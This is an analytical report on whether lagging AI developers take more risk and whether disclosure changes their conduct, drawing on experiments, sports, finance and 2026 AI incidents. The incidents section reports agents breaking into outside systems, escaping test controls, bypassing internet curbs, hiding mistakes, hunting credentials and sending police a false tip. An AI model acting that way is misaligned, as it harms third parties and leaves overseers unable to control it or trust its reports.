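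Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. On average, a race should last nine rounds. When it ended, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

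A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose the prize and all their points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race kept their points however they had played.

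Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

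The researchers had not planned to include the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but added it after seeing how players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate differs from that of each other group by a statistically significant amount, but the groups also differed in their mix of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the new group, 43% of the 90% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer significant.

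The rules may explain part of this weak response to danger. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same can expect 59 points, including half the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and collects 110.4 points, with a 6.7% chance of losing them if the maximum risk is 60% and a 10% chance if it is 90%. The expected payoffs are 103 and 99 points respectively, so choosing Unsafe once is very tempting at either risk level.

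But this cannot be the whole explanation, because most players chose Unsafe far more than once. A winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had a 34% chance of a setback in one group and a 50% chance in the other. Players could see their accumulated risk on the screen, but the higher risk does not seem to have made them more cautious.

### What being behind did to the players

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. They estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) varied with a player's position, both players' last moves and other factors. Patterns found in an exploratory search are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because researchers who check enough possible patterns will find some by luck.

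In the main estimate, the odds of choosing Unsafe fall by about a quarter for each step a player is ahead (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). If position had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up 4.8% of the time, just under the customary limit of 5%. The regression controls for each player's choice in the first round. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and the *p*-value is 0.113, which is above the limit.

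Both estimates apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. The regression lets the effect of position depend on what the players had just done, and adding up its coefficients gives a different answer in each case:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
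| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just been careful were more likely to be careless next if they had fallen behind, while players who had just been careless were more likely to be careless again if they were ahead. In a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position for all four cases, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but that result is also not significant. These findings are much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

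Unsafe choices move a player forward, so careless people tend to end up in front, which can hide any tendency for people to become careless when they fall behind. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving some players a random head start. The regression also models risk-taking as a straight-line function of race position, so it could not have found a peak just behind the leader.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. If a player had chosen Safe and the rival had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 83% higher than if both had chosen Safe (*p* = 0.002). This result is weaker in the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to choose Unsafe. In that regression, the odds rise by about a third (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may just reflect certain pairs' tendency to choose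 Unsafe throughout.

If imitation matters more than position, any developer, ahead or behind, might cut corners after seeing a rival do so. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest monitoring and credible commitments as ways to interrupt this imitation, but they did not test either.

The experiment differs most from the AI race in who bears the risk. A setback took points only from the player who had been careless, and nobody outside the game could be harmed. People might be more careful if a mistake could hurt strangers, or less careful if strangers bore all the harm. The results do not show which is more likely, although most worry about AI races concerns harm to outsiders.

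Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned 1.4 more points per round. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar assumption when they let only the winner's system cause harm. But a real company in fourth place can still be sued for releasing a dangerous product, so players far behind in the game had less reason to be careful than such a company would.

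### Language models play the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. The team also recalculated the main results of the human experiment from the public data, and its coefficients matched the originals to within 0.002. This rules out an arithmetic error but doesn't show that a new group of people would behave the same way.

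Seven models played two-player races against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, they differed far more than the groups of people had:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but individual people varied much more than copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. Humans produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two.

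Some models also chose Unsafe less often as the maximum risk rose, while the human rate hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is close to what a simple theory predicts. In the main version of Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation, where more profitable ways of playing spread through a population, the rate of Unsafe choices falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%.

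Position had no consistent effect on the models. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and compared models that were leading or tied for the lead, in the middle, or alone in last place. In some races, they added an instruction describing the company's executive as cautious or as fond of risk:

| Model and instruction | Leading | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
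| GPT-5-nano, executive very fond of risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

If the instruction didn't describe an executive, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, as the dangerous laggard theory predicts. With an instruction describing a risk-loving executive, the model took more risk when it was ahead. The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human data, that the players in front were the ones who had already been careless. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. It chose Unsafe no more than about 3% of the time in any position when the instruction described a cautious executive, and more than 80% of the time in all the other races.

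The description of the executive affected the models' choices far more than the place in the race did. Moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the least cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's attitude to risk, as shown in the gambles, was almost unrelated to how they played. If a company let a language model make such choices, the wording of the model's instructions could affect them more than whether the company was winning.

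The models also may not have understood the game well. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was tested on the rules and recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. This model was not one of the seven in the comparison, and those seven may understand more. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Retelling the game as a different story then changed some of the model's choices when P meant safe but none when Q did, although the letters would not matter to a player that followed the logic of the race.

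These games are therefore weak evidence about how companies behave, but they do show that the same incentives can produce almost any level of carelessness, depending on who is playing.

### Weightlifters

Professional sport has higher stakes than a £2 prize and provides data on thousands of decisions by experienced competitors. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies 3,763 weightlifters who competed at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006.

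Weightlifting suits the question because athletes announce the weight before each attempt. They get three attempts at each of two types of lift, and only the heaviest successful lift of each type counts. A heavier weight gains the athlete more if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete meant to take. In most other contests, researchers see only the result and have to guess whether it came from risk-taking or bad luck.

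An athlete's best and worst ranks within one competition are also more than six places apart on average. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare athletes with themselves at different ranks on the same day, which removes most of the differences in talent and temperament between athletes. They also adjusted for the weight the athlete had just attempted and whether the attempt had succeeded.

Athletes took the least risk when in first place. The weights they announced rose from first to sixth place and then fell, and from about eighteenth place down were no longer clearly different from the leader's. In sixth place, an athlete announced at least 1.8 kg more than in first, which is half the average increase between attempts. Simpler estimates, which do not fully correct for how earlier lifts affect an athlete's rank, give a difference of about 0.9 kg but also peak at sixth place.

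This is the best evidence that risk-taking first rises and then falls as a competitor drops further behind. It resembles the pattern in Liu's model, where a follower gambles until the gap becomes too large and then quits. Risk-taking peaked below second place, although the largest increase, 0.40 kg, was between first and second. The next largest, 0.24 kg, was between third and fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. An athlete in second wanted gold but had silver to lose, whereas one in sixth had no medal to protect and could still hope to win one.

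Which companies take the most risk may therefore depend on how many can gain. If only the first company to build powerful AI gains much, the one in second place has the most reason to gamble. If three or four companies can all do well, as they have so far, the most tempted may be those further back that are about to miss out.

Distances mattered as well as ranks. Most athletes had close rivals both above and below them. Compared with these athletes, those close behind one rival and far ahead of the next announced about 1.2 kg more, while those far behind the rival above and only just ahead of the one below announced about 1.2 kg less. This fits the earlier arithmetic for laggards, in which a competitor takes more risk when doing so gives it a good chance of gaining a place. The athletes also became more cautious when they had a place to lose. This effect is missing from the arithmetic, which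 has only one prize.

Athletes in sixth place took bigger risks than those in first but failed less often. At the same weight, athletes were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when they were sixth than when they were first, while an extra 1.8 kg lowered the chance of success by only about 2 points. Genakos and Pagliero put the difference between first and sixth place down to pressure, and found that athletes also failed more often at the most prestigious competitions. An AI company under the pressure of leading might also make mistakes without choosing to take more risk, though weightlifting is very different from managing a research laboratory.

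The study also bears on disclosure, though less directly than its summary suggests. Genakos and Pagliero conclude that revealing ranks leads athletes just behind the leaders to take more risk. Athletes presumably need to know their rank to respond to it. But a public board showed every attempt in these competitions, so nobody knows how much risk the same athletes would have taken without it. The study therefore doesn't show whether publishing positions raises total risk, a question on which Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree.

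### Fund managers and teams

Money managers have a reason to gamble much like that of a laggard in a race. Funds earn fees on the money they manage, and investors pour money into funds that have just done well but are slow to leave those that have done badly. In strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus scheme. Managers who rank in the top quarter at the end of the year get a bonus equal to their full salary, those in the next-highest quarter get half their salary, and those in the bottom half get nothing. A manager who is in the bottom half in July therefore has little to lose by taking more risk.

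Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 growth funds. They sorted the funds by their returns in the first part of each year and compared how much each fund's returns varied before and after mid-year. Funds that were losing at mid-year raised their risk by more than funds that were winning. Brown and Starks wrote in *strategy+business* that the effect was much stronger in the last few years of their data, which they linked to newspapers' growing attention to fund rankings.

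This result has not held up well. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the analysis with daily returns, which measure a fund's risk much more precisely than monthly ones, and the effect disappeared. The monthly figures had been misleading because a fund's returns are correlated from one day to the next. Some economists have since found the opposite, that winning funds take more risk in certain periods.

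Theory does not settle the matter either. Economists have also modelled fund contests in which the managers who are ahead at mid-year choose riskier portfolios than those who are behind. In Liu's model, a leader may gamble when its follower is about to give up. A study that looks only for recklessness among laggards would miss risk-taking by leaders.

The evidence from team sports is also mixed. Genakos and Pagliero cite research finding that losing football teams are more likely to make a risky substitution. But *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, which examined contests between professional teams, found no support for the prediction that those behind gamble in the final stage because they have nothing to lose.

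On balance, the weightlifting results are the most convincing, because the researchers could observe the risks directly and compare the same lifter at different ranks. They suggest that trailing competitors sometimes take more risk, particularly when a prize is within reach. The other results suggest that this pattern is far from universal. Failure in all these contests meant a missed lift, a poor return or a lost match. A fund manager risks other people's savings, which is closer to an AI developer's position, but a bad year for one fund does not ruin its rivals.

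### A late starter with a good safety record

China is a counterexample to the idea that those who are catching up must be careless. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his work, that his research began with a puzzle: China has achieved a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, and leads the world on many measures. When America's Federal Aviation Administration was helping India improve its air safety, it held up China as a model.

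Many people would have predicted the opposite, because China was a developing country whose technology could advance faster than its regulators could respond, and it lacks the free press and independent courts that might expose a company for hiding a danger. Ding cites the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union and the Bhopal chemical disaster in India as reasons people expect the worst AI accident to happen in China.

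One of his explanations is that airlines share a reputation. A crash in one country makes passengers nervous everywhere, so the strongest airlines gain by helping the weakest to improve. International industry associations provide much of this help. Nuclear operators set up theirs, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after Chernobyl. The shared loss of customers after a crash is a milder version of the shared disaster that restrains rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

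Reporting was harder to fix. American pilots and technicians report mistakes partly because the rules protect them when they do. In China, people feared punishment for reporting problems, and Ding counts this fear among the main obstacles to safer flying. According to his early interviews, the authorities solved the problem by increasing the punishment for staying silent. Both countries ended up with thorough reporting.

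Ding also found that these associations keep most of their information from the public. The operator of a poorly performing nuclear plant may be willing to compare its figures with those of its peers in private, but not if newspapers will print the ranking. Ding thinks that private shaming seems to work better than public shaming in the industries he has studied. This challenges the case for public disclosure, though regulators in those industries already had the power to inspect companies and shut them down.

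China's aviation record shows that a country can catch up without being reckless, but it is not a fair test of the race models. An airline cannot gain a lasting advantage over the world by skipping inspections for a month. An AI developer may believe that it could gain one by cutting corners, which would give it a reason to do so that Chinese airlines never had. An AI system may also injure people who never bought anything from its developer, whereas the people aboard a crashed plane are the airline's customers. Ding adds that AI accidents are harder to prevent because nobody has a concrete picture of what a serious one would look like.

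Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for a newsletter, reports that many groups in China are building their own safety tests, including tests of whether a model can lie to its users. His findings weaken one assumption in the case for racing, that a Chinese developer would necessarily be careless.

### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI companies take some visible precautions. Anthropic uses outside testers, for example, and OpenAI limits who can buy its security model. If companies further back published less detailed safety reports and used fewer outside testers, there would be at least four reasons to hesitate before concluding that being behind had made them careless.

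A smaller developer may do less safety work because it has fewer people. Suppose a leader and a follower each assign a tenth of their researchers to safety, which gives the leader 300 people and the follower 60. If a thorough test for one dangerous capability takes 50 people, the leader has 250 left for other safety work and the follower has 10. The follower's safety report will look much worse even though the company devotes the same share of its researchers to safety. The follower's product may still put the public in more danger, but the cause would be a lack of people, and the size of its rivals' lead would not change that.

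Leaders also have more dangerous systems. A company whose system can find unknown flaws in a web browser has more to test, and more reason to involve a government laboratory, than one whose system cannot. A follower that releases a system as capable as last year's best may reasonably rely on what others learned from a year of use. A leader can therefore do more testing than anyone else and still create most of the risk, as Fudenberg and Koh's model implies.

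Taking risks may also put a competitor ahead, as it probably did in the laboratory game. If skipping precautions saves time, some companies may be leading because they skipped them. Comparing leaders with followers would then underestimate how much being behind increases risk-taking. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the first two, and nobody knows whether it outweighs them.

Finally, ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that tests carefully but publishes little may score below one that tests less but describes its testing well. Leaders have more customers and reporters asking questions, so they have more reason to publish.

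A better test, following Genakos and Pagliero's method, would compare each company with itself over time. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have traded places both in revenue and in rankings of their models. If a company shortened its testing after losing the lead and lengthened it after regaining the lead, that would be stronger evidence than any ranking of companies against one another. It would still be far from proof, because new laws and more capable models would have arrived over the same period. There are also very few such reversals to study, whereas Genakos and Pagliero had data on tens of thousands of weightlifting attempts.

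### Policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do or how far behind they are. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must meet certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, from February 2026, does not commit the company to stop development when it lacks adequate safeguards if it has no significant lead over its competitors.

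OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival does, regardless of OpenAI's own position. It allows for the kind of response that was most common in the experiment, where players tended to become careless after their rivals had been. Anthropic's condition depends on the company's position, but it can apply to a leader as well as a laggard, because a company that is barely ahead also lacks a significant lead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is in that situation, and gives up precautions because a close second is ready to overtake it.

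The clauses show that both companies think a rival's progress or conduct could be a reason to take fewer precautions, but not that either company has acted on this. Putting the condition in writing also has some advantages. Rivals can read it and know what to expect, and the threat of a response in kind may encourage them to stay careful, as it did in Han and colleagues' simulations.

That threat restrains rivals only if they want OpenAI to stay careful. A competitor that cares only about winning may not mind if OpenAI weakens its safeguards, since the competitor bears little of the harm to the public. The conditions also require each company to judge how careful its rivals are and how far away they are. A company that overestimated a rival, as American intelligence did with Soviet missiles in 1958, could give up a precaution needlessly.

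## Does disclosure change what developers do? The evidence

In the earlier models, the threat of exposure makes a developer careful only if exposure is likely and damaging enough. Nobody has measured either for AI companies. But companies in other industries have had to publish embarrassing facts about themselves for decades, and economists have studied how they responded.

### Restaurants, factories and surgeons

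In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. From January 1998, the county had restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window: an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for a score in the 80s and a C for one in the 70s. Inspectors had given scores before, but few customers saw them. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) could measure the effect because cities within the county adopted the rule at different times. Inspection scores rose after restaurants began displaying grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

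The last figure, though famous, has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before grading began. Admissions later also fell in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading rules. The cards probably changed how customers and restaurants behaved, but nobody has shown that they prevented much illness.

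Factories are a closer comparison to AI developers than restaurants are, because their pollution harms the neighbours, while the people at risk in a restaurant are customers who can eat somewhere else. After the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released every year, but the law did not limit the amounts. The government published the first figures from this Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shashank Konar and Mark Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies with the worst share price reactions later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

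Investors presumably cared more about future lawsuits and clean-up bills than about the neighbours. Disclosure worked here because it told people with money at stake something they had not known. But the factories calculated their own figures. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that some large reported reductions did not show up in the readings. The figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful. Other pollution laws also became stricter in the same years, so the inventory can't account for the whole decline.

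Disclosure can change a company's behavior even when its customers cannot easily switch to another supplier. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal law required the larger ones to mail every household an annual report listing any violations of drinking-water rules. Those suppliers cut their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households that receive these reports can complain to people who have power over the supplier.

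The best-documented failure of disclosure is in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly people with heart disease in these two states, whether or not they had surgery, with those in the rest of the country. It found that the report cards led surgeons to operate on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse and cost more to treat. New York's published death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But the adjustment could not capture everything a surgeon could see at the bedside, so surgeons could easily improve their scores by turning away difficult patients.

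Similarly, AI developers could improve their record by testing less, because most of the incidents they reported in 2026 happened during tests or training.

The successful schemes gave people a letter grade, a quantity or a list of violations that they could compare across companies, and the information reached customers, investors or officials who could act on it. Independent checking also mattered. Restaurants could not grade themselves, but factories estimated their own emissions and could report too little. The surgeons' figures were comparable and public, but surgeons could influence them by choosing which patients to treat.

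### The incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 were a much harder test of AI companies' openness. In the most serious ones, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) used outside computers without permission.

| What happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July | A team saw early signs in late May; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face reported a breach on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible | OpenAI paused some training |
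| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | Late July, after a search of old test records | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic paused external cyber tests from 23 July until late August |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, starting in mid-May | Weeks before OpenAI spoke about it | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | OpenAI promised reporting rules |
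| OpenAI's models hid mistakes, looked for login credentials or posted files online, in six cases going back to October 2025 | Unclear | OpenAI, 16 September | OpenAI published the rules with the cases |
| OpenAI's agents interacted unexpectedly with US government websites | Unclear | OpenAI, 25 September | OpenAI announced a wider training pause |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | By late September | The Wall Street Journal, 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release |

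This list is far from complete. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (The Business Times). In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, Engadget). *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express) reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months late.

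The largest number came from a government inquiry. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges intrusions into foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the case also involves Australian government websites, and that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations about its agents' intrusions, most of which the public had not heard about. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

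How quickly a company disclosed an incident seems to have depended partly on who else knew about it. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI faced no such pressure over the wiki incident, in which researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints OpenAI's full explanation, which is that it saw the incident as another example of a problem it had already described in research publications.

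Anthropic's disclosure is a counterexample. Two of the three organisations did not know that a Claude model had been in their systems until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic could probably have stayed silent about those two breaches for some time, though it may have expected them to come to light eventually.

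### Did the incident or the disclosure change conduct?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert on 19 July prompted the company to begin stopping the tests involved, two days before it told the public. According to California's complaint, however, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts, the discovery of an attack led to the first measures, and the publicity came later.

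Knowledge inside OpenAI had not been enough on its own. In late May, a team had noticed agents reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that meant, and the tests resumed. Employees had also warned for years about weak security, and five people told Reuters that such warnings had reached OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* ("OpenAI, warned for years by its own employees"). One complaint was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check. In August, after the attack, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who ran its production systems to security work.

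The longer pauses are harder to attribute to disclosure. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. By then, it had faced a month of public criticism, but it had also learned more about what had gone wrong and was preparing a more capable model, Astra, which gave it private reasons to stop.

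September's pause followed the same pattern. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traces it to 20 September, when an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead connects it with the agents' probing of government websites. In both accounts, the pause stems from something OpenAI learned about its own agents. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of its disclosure about the government websites, so we can't tell from the timing whether it would have paused without disclosing anything.

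GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case for the view that bad test results can restrain a developer without public pressure. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays that OpenAI gave up the October release because of how the model behaved in internal tests. The public learned of the tests and the decision at the same time. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face incident, while regulators and reporters were watching, so OpenAI would have had to consider how a second disaster would look.

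The wiki incident comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI knew about it for weeks before the public did. As far as the reports show, OpenAI told nobody outside the company during those weeks. One day after the story appeared, OpenAI admitted that its reporting practices needed to change, and 11 days later it published new rules. Exposure therefore changed what OpenAI disclosed. There is no sign that it changed how fast the company developed its models, and OpenAI may already have fixed whatever it thought needed fixing.

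Disclosure had its clearest effect on a rival. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 records of its own cyber tests for similar incidents and found the three breaches. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, a week before it told the public, so its own disclosure can't have caused the halt. OpenAI's disclosure very probably did, because it prompted Anthropic's search.

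The earlier models of exposure rely on punishment or on a rival's threat to respond in kind. OpenAI's announcement instead gave Anthropic a reason to look for a problem it didn't know it had. Airlines and nuclear operators share accident reports to help each other find such problems. A report can help even if customers never read it, but it has to be published promptly. Anthropic could have started its search in late May or June if OpenAI had understood and published the first signs then.

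### Did rivals slow down?

Besides stopping its external tests, Anthropic briefly halted internal cyber evaluations and moved about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also paused some training, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. These steps took time and money. But halting a dangerous test is different from halting the development of a more capable model, and a company that halted only the test would know less about what it was building.

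On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. It proposed three steps, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026): letting outside evaluators work inside each company, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, but neither promise requires a company to slow down.

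Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both argued for continuing to develop AI quickly. Yet Meta delayed one of its own models, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026). Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that companies could be careful without an industry-wide slowdown. Meta may have delayed the model because of what it saw happen to OpenAI, or because of its own tests.

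By November, the pauses had had little visible effect on product releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new flagship models that month. But companies finish much of the work on a model months before they sell it, so a slowdown in August or September might not show until 2027. Outsiders also can't see how much computing power a company is using for training. On the available evidence, the incidents led to pauses of a few weeks at the companies directly involved and no visible change of pace across the industry.

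### What exposure has cost so far

Polluters' share prices fell on the day the figures came out. Investors reacted much less harshly to Anthropic, which held its huge share sale less than four months after admitting to three breaches and within weeks of the further incidents in October. Anthropic might have raised more with a clean record, and it had no public share price in July by which to measure the reaction. But any penalty was too small to spoil the sale. Some buyers may even have taken the breaches as evidence of how capable the models were.

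Governments have been slower, and their penalties are still uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A source quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said that the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI's announcement in July, so disclosure did not start the inquiry. The incidents did give the agency something specific to ask about. In mid-October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

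California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first such case by a state over the cyberattacks. It accuses the company of misleading consumers about its safety testing and of creating a public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. In his announcement, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he makes the economists' point about externalities in plain terms by objecting to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

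California's complaint uses OpenAI's published statements as evidence against the company, contrasting its assurances that it tested models under strict control with its later account of how the agents escaped. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major laboratory had found, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports.

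Other developers could conclude from the suit that OpenAI is in court because it published so much, and publish less (the penalty on candour described earlier), or that it was sued over broken promises and unreported incidents, and report sooner. The complaint mostly supports the second reading, since it accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiry with redacted messages and material that was already public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. A court's decision could settle which lesson companies learn, but that may take years.

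### OpenAI's own rules, and outsiders in the laboratory

Under rules that OpenAI published on 16 September, any employee can flag model misbehaviour, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. The company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases that involve third parties will usually take longer. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

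Such a process would probably have made the wiki incident public sooner. But the slowest track covers the cases outsiders most need to know about, because their own systems may be at risk. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, which would help if it did so routinely. The company also decides which track each case goes on, and missing a deadline would harm only its reputation.

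Readers also cannot use the reports to compare developers. OpenAI says its six cases are individual examples and do not show how often its models misbehave. A customer who knows that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times can conclude little without knowing how many tests it ran, how serious each case was, and what the figure would be at Anthropic or Google.

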